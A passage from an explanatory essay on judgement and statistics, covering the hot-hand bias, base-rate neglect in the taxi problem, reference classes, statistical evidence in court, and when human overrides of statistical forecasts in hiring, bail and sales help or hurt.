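| TTT | none | |
| TTH | none | |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

He records a share for six of the sequences, and those shares average (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + ½ + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42 per cent, although the coin is fair.

You can see that the coin is fair by counting flips instead of sequences. Over the whole table he writes down eight flips, and four are heads. The average of the shares is lower because each sequence counts equally, even though HHH contributes two heads and HTT only one tail. Heads tend to come in bunches within a sequence, and averaging by sequence gives less weight to each flip in a bunch.

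The 1985 study used the same procedure, calculating a percentage for each player and then averaging over the players. The bias persists even over 100 shots. If a player has a constant 50 per cent chance of making each one, the expected percentage after three hits is about 8 points lower than after three misses. If the hot hand were an illusion, the Cornell players should have had a lower percentage after a run of hits than after a run of misses, but theirs was slightly higher.

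Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the bias for each player separately, and the average difference rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. One player never took a shot after three hits in a row. Of the other 25, 19 shot better after hits than after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo compare the 13-point difference with the 12-point gap between the best and median three-point shooters in the National Basketball Association (NBA) in the 2015–16 season.

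They found the same thing in other data. In a replication with Olympic players, who took 40 shots each, the reported difference was −2 points. The bias is about 20 points in a series that short, so the corrected difference is +18. In the NBA's annual three-point contest, the corrected difference over 28 years was 8 points.

This shows that the 1985 study gave no good reason to call the belief an illusion. It is less clear how common hot hands are. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) reanalysed the Cornell data with tests that allow for the number of players. Only one player's shots were clearly not random. He missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. When they excluded him, they found little evidence of streaks. They also calculated that none of the four controlled shooting experiments was large enough to reliably detect a hot hand of plausible size,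 so the failure to find one in the other players is only weak evidence that they had none.

Real games are harder to study, because a player who has just made three shots may try a more difficult one, and defenders may crowd him. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, used tracking data from two NBA seasons to estimate how likely each shot was to go in, based on factors such as its distance and the nearest defender. Some players beat that estimate after a run of successes. Kemba Walker made 52 per cent of his shots after making three in a row, about 11 percentage points more than expected after correcting for errors in the model, though he took only 62 such shots. But the average player did slightly worse than expected after making several in a row.

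Mistakes in the analysis can also favour the popular belief. In *From streaks to synergies*, Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues (2026) report that NBA teams win 54.5 per cent of the games that follow a win, and they treat anything above 50 per cent as a sign that one win makes another more likely. But if half the teams won 65 per cent of their games and half won 35 per cent, with no momentum, the figure would also be 54.5 per cent (0.65² + 0.35²), because a team that has just won is more likely to be a good team. Their better evidence is that winning streaks of six games were about 15 per cent more common in the real order of each team's results than in shuffled orders.

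The players were therefore right to reject the claim that streaks are pure chance, although none of them could have pointed to the fault in the method. It is still unclear whether they exaggerate the effect. Miller and Sanjurjo accept that players may sometimes see a hot hand that isn't there, but they have some evidence that players can recognise one. They asked semi-professionals to rank their teammates by how much each one's shooting improved after three hits in a row. The rankings correlated at about 0.6 with the results of a shooting experiment that the rankers hadn't watched.

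### Guessing which findings will hold up

People may remember the famous case of the hot hand because the players turned out to have a point. A fairer test is to ask ordinary people about many findings without telling them which ones held up. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) did this in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, using 27 well-known findings that other researchers had tried to replicate by repeating the study to see whether they got the same result. The team gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology a plain description of each finding and asked whether it would replicate.

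The participants were right 59 per cent of the time, only a little better than chance. Fourteen of the findings replicated, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 52 per cent. If a finding has an even chance of failing, one participant's doubt should raise that chance to only about 59 per cent.

The group did far better when its members agreed. According to the team's summary, Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, nine of the ten findings that most people were confident in replicated. None of the four that most people confidently doubted did, and five of the 13 that divided opinion did. The one confident mistake was the plausible-sounding finding that people feel worse about their own lives after comparing themselves with someone whom everybody likes and respects.

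*It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes Hoogeveen and colleagues, who conclude that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate and blame a scientific culture that strives for "newsworthy, extreme, and sexy findings". Journals have a reason to prefer surprising results, but a surprising result from one small study is often a fluke. A reader who thinks "that can't be right" about such a study is drawing on a lifetime of watching people, which the paper's statistics leave out.

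Research experience doesn't seem to add much to people's ability to predict which findings will replicate. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) asked groups of beginners and more experienced judges about 100 claims, then checked their answers against 29 good replications. The beginners classified 69 per cent correctly and the experienced judges 61 per cent, but the two were almost identical on a finer measure of accuracy. The beginners had some training in social science, so they weren't typical of the general public, and both groups discussed the claims before giving their final answers.

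People judge better when they also have the data. Hoogeveen and colleagues told about half of their participants how strong the original evidence was, and that half got 67 per cent right. People's success may also depend on the subject, because everyone has seen a great deal of human behaviour but almost nobody has as much experience of, say, tumours in mice. Marcoci and colleagues describe a study that asked experts to predict whether repeats of five cancer experiments on mice would find a statistically significant effect. None of the five replicated, and the experts' predictions were correct only 30 per cent of the time.

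## How to weigh an experience against a base rate

The people who guessed which findings would replicate did better when they knew how strong the original evidence was. Anyone with both an experience and a statistic has to decide how much each should change their beliefs. Bayes' rule gives an exact answer in simple cases.

### The taxi problem

A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. The court tests him in similar conditions, and he names each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

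If green and blue cabs cause such accidents in proportion to their numbers, blue cabs cause 15 of every 100, and the witness calls 12 of those cabs blue. Green cabs cause the other 85, and he wrongly calls 17 of those blue. So he says "blue" 29 times and is right 12 times, or 41 per cent of the time.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, reach the same figure with Bayes' rule in odds form. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 15 per cent chance means odds of 15/85. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This witness says "blue" 80 per cent of the time when the cab is blue and 20 per cent of the time when it is green, so the ratio is 4. The rule is:

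new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here that gives odds of 15/85 × 80/20 = 12/17, which is a probability of 12/(12 + 17), or 41 per cent. The report nearly triples the chance that the cab was blue, but the cab was still probably green.

Blue is more likely than not only if the new odds exceed 1, which requires a likelihood ratio above 85/15, or about 5.7. A witness who is equally accurate with both colours would need to be right more than 85 per cent of the time. A second witness who is just as accurate as the first and also says "blue" would also be enough. Their ratios multiply to 4 × 4 = 16, the odds become 240/85, and the probability rises to 74 per cent.

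That multiplication is correct only if the witnesses are independent, meaning that whatever colour the cab was, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If an orange street lamp fooled them both, their agreement multiplies the odds by less than 16. If they would always have agreed, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 41 per cent.

Evidence is much stronger when false alarms are rare. Suppose a single witness still recognises 80 per cent of blue cabs but calls only 5 per cent of green ones blue. His likelihood ratio is 80/5 = 16, so his report alone is as strong as those of the two witnesses together. Rare false alarms are also why base rates seldom give people a reason to doubt that a striking event happened to them. Suppose the city resident is at her station late at night, when thieves strike on one journey in 4,000. If she gets a bad feeling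 about a man beside her on 90 per cent of the journeys when someone is about to rob her, and on 2 per cent of the others, the likelihood ratio is 45 and the chance that he is a thief is only about 1 per cent. But if she watches him pull the phone out of her bag, the base rate hardly matters, because people almost never see that when it isn't happening. Even if it occurred on one innocent journey in a million, the odds that he took the phone would be more than 200 to 1.

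### How people answer it

According to Tversky and Kahneman, the median and most common answers are typically 80 per cent, the witness's accuracy, rather than 41. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave the problem, with the colours swapped, mainly to applicants to the Hebrew University. Thirty-six per cent answered 80, and only about 10 per cent came near 41.

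The witness is right about 80 per cent of all cabs, but when he names the rarer colour he is right only 12 times in 29, because there are so many cabs of the other colour for him to mistake. She thinks people are tempted to reason that, since he is right 80 per cent of the time, there must be an 80 per cent chance that he is right this time.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain this error. In an experiment that Bar-Hillel describes, people chose between arguments that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, and that both did. Half chose the witness alone, even though the correct argument was among the options. Doctors and medical students make the same mistake. Sixty of them at Harvard Medical School considered a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. Almost half said that a person who tests positive has a 95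 per cent chance of having the disease. The right answer is about 2 per cent, which eleven of them gave.

People use base rates under some conditions. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15 per cent. They also tried a version in which the two companies are the same size but green cabs cause 85 per cent of the accidents. The correct answer is still 41 per cent, but the median answer fell to 60, apparently because people had reason to think the drivers of green cabs were reckless. A base rate that suggests a cause seems to influence people more than a bare count, even where the two should carry equal weight.

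Some early findings also made base-rate neglect look more complete than it is. In a 1973 experiment, people read a description of a man drawn from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and their guesses about his job barely depended on whether the group had 30 engineers or 70. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of this experiment. On average, respondents put the chance that the man was an engineer at 52 per cent when the group had 30 engineers and 68 per cent when it had 70. If 52 per cent was right with 30 engineers, the answer with 70 should have been about 86 per cent. The respondents adjusted for the base rate, but only about half as much as they should have.

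Averages like these can hide how differently people answer. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues find in *How People Use Statistics* that answers to such problems cluster around several values, and that small changes in wording can move people from one cluster to another. Their explanation is that people use only the numbers attached to whatever feature has caught their attention. Someone who answers 15 per cent in the taxi problem, as if the witness had said nothing, has also ignored half the evidence. The friend who replies to every story about the station with the citywide crime rate makes the same mistake.

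### Weighing your own record

The taxi witness reported on a single event. People also use experience to judge how something usually affects them, and then they have to decide how much weight to give their own record relative to the average for everyone else.

Suppose trials find that a tablet reduces headache pain by an average of 2 points on a 10-point scale, but a woman who tries it for several headaches finds that it makes no difference. How much she should expect it to help her depends on two quantities. The first is how much people's true responses to the tablet vary, measured by their standard deviation, *t*. The second is the noise in each comparison she makes between a treated and an untreated headache, measured by its standard deviation, *s*. The comparisons are noisy because headaches vary for many other reasons.

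If she knew only the average for everyone, her estimate of her own response would typically be off by about *t*. If she relied only on the average of *n* comparisons of her own, it would typically be off by *s*/√*n*, because noise partly cancels out. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by 1 divided by its squared error. The weight on her own record is then

*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²/*n*)

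and the average for everyone gets the rest. If *s* is 3, the results are as follows.

| Comparisons | Weight on her record if *t* = 1 | Estimated relief | Weight on her record if *t* = 0.2 | Estimated relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.8 points | 0.004 | 2.0 points |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 1.7 |

If people differ a lot in how they respond, she should conclude from nine failures that the tablet probably does about half as much for her as for most people. If they hardly differ, the failures are almost certainly bad luck, and she should still expect nearly the full benefit. Her own record deserves more weight than the average once *n* is greater than *s*²/*t*², which is 9 comparisons when *t* is 1 and 225 when *t* is 0.2.

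With matters of taste, *t* is large and *s* is small. If people's ratings of durian have a standard deviation of 30 points (*t*) and one person's rating varies by 10 from one tasting to the next (*s*), a single tasting gets a weight of 900/(900 + 100), or 0.9, so people can find out whether they like durian by trying it, without a controlled trial.

So "everyone is different" is a claim about *t*, and it is hard to check. If each patient in a trial made one comparison, the results would have a standard deviation of √(*t*² + *s*²), which is 3.2 points when *t* is 1 and 3.0 when *t* is 0.2. In either case, some patients would report great relief and others would report getting worse, even though the tablet works almost equally well for everyone when *t* is 0.2. To separate real differences from noise, researchers have to test the same people repeatedly.

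The formula also assumes that her record is unbiased. Averaging removes noise but not a mistake that recurs every time. Statin patients who compared months with tablets to months without would have measured mostly the effect of expectation, however long they continued. If people's records carry a lasting bias that varies between them with a standard deviation of *b*, the weight becomes *t*²/(*t*² + *b*² + *s*²/*n*). If *b* is as large as *t*, a person's own record never deserves more than half the weight, even after a lifetime of observations. Blinding, as in the statin trial, reduces *b*.

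The noise also has to be independent from one comparison to the next. Nine comparisons from the same stressful fortnight provide less evidence than nine independent ones, because the stress affected many of them.

The weighting works best when both people's responses and the noise follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Otherwise, the formula still gives the best fixed weights, but another method may do better. Imagine a drug that does nothing to 99 people in 100 and raises the other person's pain score by 30 points on a 100-point scale. With *s* at 3, the formula gives a single observation a weight of about a half. If a patient's score jumps by 30, the formula therefore estimates the drug's effect on her at about 15 points, although the true effect on any patient is either 0 or 30. Noise with *s* at 3 almost never produces a jump of 30, so she can be practically certain that the drug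 affects her. A patient whose score rises by 3 can be just as certain that it doesn't affect her. Severe allergies are like this, and one bad reaction can outweigh a reassuring average.

### Which average?

The headache patient also has to decide whose average to use. The trial's average covers everyone who took part, but she might have more in common with the women in it, the people over fifty or those with migraine, and each group may have a different average. The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with an Englishman who has tuberculosis. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine Englishmen in ten but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct, but he can't tell from either one what Madeira will do to him.

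Philosophers call this the reference class problem and often treat it as a flaw in the theory that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival theories, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, have their own versions of it. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor can say that "30 per cent" describes only how confident she is about this patient, but she still has to decide which facts should determine her confidence.

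The choice of base rate can change the answer completely. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagines a witness who sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall man commit a murder. Only one man in ten million has all four features, and the defendant, Mullins, has them. If there are a billion men in the world, about 100 fit the description, so without further evidence the chance that Mullins is the killer is 1 per cent. If we also know that the killer was one of the 50,000 men in Mullins's town, the same testimony makes the chance 99.5 per cent, because the odds before the testimony are about 1 in 50,000 and the likelihood ratio is ten million.

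The taxi problem has this difficulty too. The answer of 41 per cent uses the share of blue cabs in the whole city. If blue cabs make up 60 per cent of those working near the accident at night, the odds that the cab was blue are 60/40 × 4 = 6, which is a probability of 86 per cent. A local who reports seeing mostly blue cabs there may therefore know something that should change the answer a good deal, though someone should check this by counting the cabs.

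A common rule is to use the narrowest group for which there are reliable figures, but narrow groups are small. Suppose an operation causes complications in 5 per cent of 10,000 patients, but in 3 of the 20 (15 per cent) who had the same combination of age and illness as a man who is considering it. If the true rates of such subgroups usually differ from the overall rate by about 2 percentage points, the weighting formula applies again, with the subgroup in place of the individual. Chance alone would move the rate in a group of 20 by about 5 points, so the subgroup's figure gets a weight of only 0.14 and the best estimate of his risk is about 6.4 per cent. If 30 out of 200 similar patients had complications, the rate would still be 15 per cent, but its weight would be 0.63 and the estimate would be about 11 per cent.

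The reply "but I'm not like those people" is good only if the person can name a feature that changes the rate, and if that feature isn't just one of hundreds they could have named. Someone who looks for a comparison group only after seeing an unwelcome figure can nearly always find one with a better rate. It is fairer to choose the group before looking up its rate, by asking what is likely to affect the outcome.

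### When courts refuse the odds

People sometimes accept the figure for the right group and still won't act on it. The standard examples come from law. *Visualizing Probabilistic Proof* (2015) traces one of them to a 1977 book by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. In the version in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012), a thousand people attend a stadium event, but only ten of them bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who was there. The only evidence against him is that 99 per cent of the crowd were gatecrashers. Most people think a court shouldn't find against him, but they would accept a video of him climbing the fence, even if such videos were no more than 99 per cent reliable.

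The bus case is based on a real lawsuit. Late one night in Massachusetts, Mrs Smith was injured because of a badly driven bus. She couldn't say whose bus it was, but only one company had a franchise to run a bus line on that street. The court ruled against her in 1945, saying that at most "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" her claim. Philosophers have since simplified the case. In Enoch and colleagues' version, the Blue Bus Company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area, and a court won't hold it liable on that ground alone, but will if an eyewitness who is 70 per cent reliable identifies the bus as the company's.

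The comparison is fair only if "70 per cent reliable" means that out of 100 buses she identifies as the company's, about 70 really are, which is how Enoch and colleagues define it. The taxi witness's 80 per cent means something else, since he was right only 41 per cent of the time when he said "blue".

Mock jurors share the intuition. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) discusses an earlier finding by the psychologist Gary Wells that jurors reacted differently to an 80 per cent chance that the defendant was responsible than to evidence of his responsibility that was 80 per cent reliable. In Wells's bus cases, jurors who had a witness were far more likely to find against the company than those who had only the statistic, though both groups thought it about equally likely that the company was responsible. The jurors with only the statistic had taken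 the base rate into account, which most people fail to do in the taxi problem, but were still unwilling to base a verdict on it.

They may have doubted the figure without saying so, since a company can own 70 per cent of the buses in an area but few of those on the street in question. Thomson's best example rules this out. Tice and Simonson both hate Summers, and while he is hunting they separately fire all their pellets at him, 95 from Tice and five from Simonson. One pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell whose it was. The numbers are certain and there is no better group to put the pellet in, so the probability that Tice killed him is 95 per cent. Thomson expects readers to feel at least as uneasy about convicting Tice of murder as about making a cab company pay for an accident because it ran six out of ten of the cabs in town that night.

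Thomson thinks people find the evidence in these cases lacking because it has no causal connection to the fact. If a witness says the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why she says so. The size of the red fleet has no such connection with the accident. Thomson doesn't object to statistics as such, since they can have a causal connection too. If a firm's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

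Thomson compares the jury to a man called Alfred, who believes that his acquaintance Bert will lose a lottery because Bert has only five of the hundred tickets. Alfred has an excellent reason for his belief, but even if Bert loses, Alfred didn't know that he would and was lucky to be right. Other people make the same distinction. Ebert (2018) reports studies in which about 90 per cent of respondents said that nobody can know from the odds alone that a ticket will lose, though about 80 per cent said a person could be justified in believing it. Thomson argues that a jury that convicts Tice on the numbers would likewise be lucky if its verdict were true, and that it is unjust to punish someone on that basis.

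The difficulty with Thomson's view is that a jury that trusts a witness also needs some luck, since the witness may be mistaken. She answers that the jury has to be sure enough, by the court's standard, that there is a causal link which guarantees that the verdict is correct. But if the witness is wrong 30 per cent of the time, it is hard to see why the company should prefer that risk to an equal risk of error from market-share evidence.

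Enoch and colleagues explain the intuition without appealing to causes. They call a belief "sensitive" if the person probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, so a verdict based on her testimony is sensitive. A verdict based on market share is not, because Blue Bus would have owned 70 per cent of the buses whoever hit Mrs Smith. They think courts rightly accept DNA evidence, though it is also statistical, because an innocent man's DNA would probably not have matched.

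This difference closely matches the two parts of Bayes' rule. Evidence that would probably have been different if the claim were false has a high likelihood ratio, while a market share sets the old odds, which are the same whether or not the claim is true. But the new odds depend equally on both parts. Sensitivity therefore explains why a market share feels like a different kind of evidence, but it doesn't show that 70 per cent from one source should count for less than 70 per cent from the other.

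Enoch and colleagues accept this. They ask whether you would want your children to live under a criminal justice system that convicts only on evidence that can give knowledge, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism, because a wrongful conviction harms an innocent person just as much whatever kind of evidence led to it.

Enoch and colleagues distrust bare statistics in court for a practical reason. Suppose John is outside the stadium and knows that courts convict based on the share of gatecrashers in the crowd. If 98 per cent of the crowd have climbed the fence, a court will convict him even if he buys a ticket. If few have, the same kind of statistic will protect him even if he climbs it. His choice barely affects his chance of punishment, so the law gives him little reason to pay. The argument is strong for gatecrashers but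 weaker for bus companies, which might well drive more carefully if courts made them pay damages in proportion to their market share. Enoch and colleagues concede that courts have no practical reason to distrust statistics more than witnesses where the incentives don't support the distinction.

Others argue that the evidence itself differs. The philosopher Martin Smith observes that when a reliable witness turns out to be wrong, we want an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. When the 70 per cent figure points to the wrong company, no explanation is needed, because we expected that to happen three times in ten. Smith holds that only evidence whose failure would need explaining can justify a verdict. Silva (2025), in *Legal Standards of Proof*, discusses exceptions in which purely statistical evidence passes this test and so can meet the law's standard.

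The dispute is therefore mainly about what a court may do to somebody, and both sides agree on the probabilities. One sign of this is that the reluctance to rely on statistics largely disappears when nobody is accused. Enoch and colleagues mention a deli whose sandwiches have a questionable record. Nobody thinks it unfair to eat elsewhere without proof that today's sandwich is bad. Similarly, someone who had to bet on which company's bus hit Mrs Smith should bet the same amount whether the evidence is the market share or the witness's testimony.

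Blame may make the difference. Enoch and colleagues raise the possibility that blaming someone requires knowledge rather than just a high probability, but leave open whether this idea can be worked out. The philosopher Lewis Ross notes that an important argument against bare statistics in criminal cases depends on this idea, and that it is controversial whether civil judgments involve blame. If they don't, blame can't explain why people also object to making a bus company pay on statistics alone.

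Courts should consider base rates when judging a witness, even if they are right never to punish on a base rate alone. A court that held the blue cab company liable whenever the taxi witness said "blue" would do so in 29 of the 100 imagined accidents, and the company would be innocent in 17 of those. Similarly, the station's theft rate gives the resident on the platform a strong reason to doubt her feeling that the man beside her is a thief, though it would be a poor reason to accuse him. She can still move her bag to her other shoulder, which does him no harm.

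## When overriding a statistical prediction improves it

Courts hesitate to act on odds alone partly because a verdict assigns blame. Forecasting whether a patient will relapse involves no blame, so accuracy matters most. Someone with a statistical forecast can follow it or override it by acting on their own judgement instead. The evidence on which is wiser goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl.

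### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple formulas at forecasting outcomes ranging from success at college to violent behaviour. Each formula multiplied a few measurements, such as test scores, by fixed weights and added up the results. The judges had all the information used in the formula and more, yet the formula was more accurate in almost every study, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). That paper reflects both sides of the debate over intuition, since Kahneman had spent his career documenting its errors and Klein had spent his studying the intuitive skill of people such as fire commanders.

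In a 2000 meta-analysis, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of formulas with clinicians' judgments, most of them from medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in eight, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. Formulas had some of their largest advantages in diagnosing throat infections and in predicting suicide attempts and job turnover. Meehl remarked that no other controversy in social science had so many varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction" (quoted in Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*).

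Because 65 of the 136 studies were ties, they are stronger evidence that clinicians seldom beat the formula on accuracy than that they usually lose to it. A tie still favours the formula in practice, because it costs almost nothing to use. But the studies cover only problems where a formula was feasible, since building one requires many similar past cases with reliably recorded outcomes.

### A model of the judge

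In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied why clinicians predict less accurately than statistical models. He asked 29 clinicians to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic from the results of a personality test with 11 scales. He then built a model of each clinician by finding the weights on the 11 scales that best reproduced that clinician's judgements. The weights reflected the clinician's habits, including bad ones, and took no account of the patients' true diagnoses. On new cases, the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

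The model contained no information that the clinician lacked, so its advantage must have come from consistency. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions because they are tired, have just seen a similar patient, or notice a different number first. The model applies the clinician's usual weights every time.

Suppose a clinician's usual rule would correlate with the truth at 0.5 if she always followed it, but her day-to-day variation increases the variance of her judgements by 50%. Her actual judgements will then correlate with the truth at 0.5/√1.5, or about 0.41. A model that copies her rule without the variation would correlate at 0.5.

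A formula with weights fitted to real outcomes can also use cues too weak for people to notice, because statistical analysis can detect them. Kahneman and Klein think this advantage matters most where outcomes are hard to predict. Where a simple, strong cue exists, people who get enough practice and quick feedback usually find it.

Goldberg's clinicians saw only the test results, so they had no other information that could have justified departing from the rule. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that formulas should be expected to outperform people under these conditions, because fitting a model to past cases is the most efficient way to use information that both have. But if a person has information the model lacks, and it is more closely tied to the outcome than the model's inputs are, following the model makes the decision worse.

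### The broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example of information that justifies overriding a statistical prediction. A formula based on a man's habits gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning.

Psychologists still use "broken leg" for any fact that justifies an override. The example is convincing because the fact combines several features, and many facts that people treat as broken legs lack at least one.

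To improve a statistical prediction, an override has to use a fact the formula leaves out. If a risk score already includes age, a doctor who raises the estimate because the patient is 80 is counting age twice.

The fact also has to be strongly linked to the outcome, and Bayes' rule shows how strongly. A 90 per cent chance means odds of 9 to 1 that the man will go. Suppose he has a cold on 10 per cent of the evenings when he goes out and 20 per cent of the evenings when he stays in. Learning that he has a cold halves the odds to 4.5 to 1, so there is still an 82 per cent chance that he will go. Now suppose he has a leg in plaster on one in 10,000 of his evenings out and one in 100 of his evenings at home. Learning this cuts the odds to 0.09 to 1, or a chance of about 8 per cent. When the formula gives a 90 per cent chance of going, a fact has to be more than nine times as common on evenings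 at home as on evenings out to make him more likely to stay in. If the formula had given only a 60 per cent chance, the cold would have been enough.

Finally, the fact that justifies an override should be rare. If it is common, there will be enough past cases to add it to the formula, which will weigh it more consistently than a person can. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which doctors use to judge the risk from bleeding in the gut, leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, although these drugs make severe bleeding more likely. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives this as an example of something a doctor can find out by asking. A doctor is right to consider it, but because so many people take these drugs, it would be better in the long run to test whether adding them improves the score.

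Rarity also limits how often anyone should override. Someone who rejects one forecast in three can't be responding only to rare facts.

### Why people find too many broken legs

Every case has something unusual about it. Suppose a manager notices 20 details about each job applicant, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of seeming decisive when it means nothing. She will find at least one false reason to override the prediction for 64 per cent of applicants (1 − 0.95^20).

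Feeling certain doesn't help a person tell sound intuitions from mistaken ones. Kahneman and Klein say that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, rather than on how good it is. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

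Many people who override forecasts never find out whether doing so helped. A manager who turns down an applicant doesn't see how well that person would have worked, and a judge who jails a defendant doesn't learn whether the defendant would have come back to court. They see how some of their overrides turned out, but not what would have happened if they had followed the forecast.

In laboratory experiments, advice from an algorithm can make people's predictions more accurate, but people typically misjudge when to depart from it, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Laboratory volunteers may have little experience of the task, though, so studies of people who override forecasts at work are also useful.

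### Hiring

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The firms wanted people who would stay, because the median worker left after 99 days and the first few weeks were paid training.

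The test was useful. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. Locations began using the test at different times, so the economists could compare people hired with and without it. After allowing for differences between locations and hiring dates, they found that people hired with the test stayed substantially longer on average.

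The economists then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one had applied and not been hired. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the economists compared managers whose applicants had similar ratings. We would expect the opposite if managers made exceptions only when they knew something that the test had missed. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires.

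Perhaps the managers were giving up some loyalty to get more productive workers. The economists knew the output per hour of about a quarter of the workers and found no sign of this among them. A more serious problem is that they didn't know who had received a job offer. If a green applicant turned down a job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire would look like an exception. Managers also chose how many exceptions to make, and some may have made more because their green applicants were unusually weak. The economists tried to allow for both possibilities, but a trial that randomly took away some managers' discretion would have been better evidence.

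### Bail

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large American city who decide which defendants to release before trial. By law, these judges must consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or arrest for a new crime. An algorithm estimates this risk and recommends release or detention, but judges often override it.

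A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient, without misjudging risk. To separate leniency from skill, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those 80 with what the rate would have been if the 80 with the lowest risk scores had been released.

Some of those 80 low scorers were people she had jailed, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. But defendants came before judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. The economists could therefore use the behavior of similar defendants whom other judges released to estimate what the jailed ones would have done.

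On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they apparently differed in how they used information that wasn't on paper. In a survey about when to set money bail, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable effect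 on misconduct.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, gives the number of judges as 62. The ten per cent who overrode well were therefore about six people, so the evidence about what made them good is weaker than the evidence that most judges' overrides did harm. Those six would also have been hard to pick out in advance. They had about as much experience as the other judges and similar political affiliations, and the one notable difference was that they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They were identified by a record of their overrides and the results, the kind of record that d'Amador refused to accept in 1837.

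### Sales forecasts

Overrides have a better record in sales forecasting. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where planners could adjust software's prediction of demand for each product. In three companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average.

Large adjustments tended to help more, and small ones often made the forecast worse, as we would expect from the broken-leg conditions. A planner who doubles a forecast probably knows about a specific event, such as a promotion that starts next week, while one who adds 3 per cent may just have a feeling about the number. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, probably because planners hoped for high sales. Based on these results, a company could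 let planners adjust a forecast only if they can name the event behind the change and expect its effect to be large.

### Keeping discretion in child protection

The bail study shows that most judges would have done better to follow the algorithm, but not that they would have done better without one. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested what happens when people get a score to help with a decision they already make.

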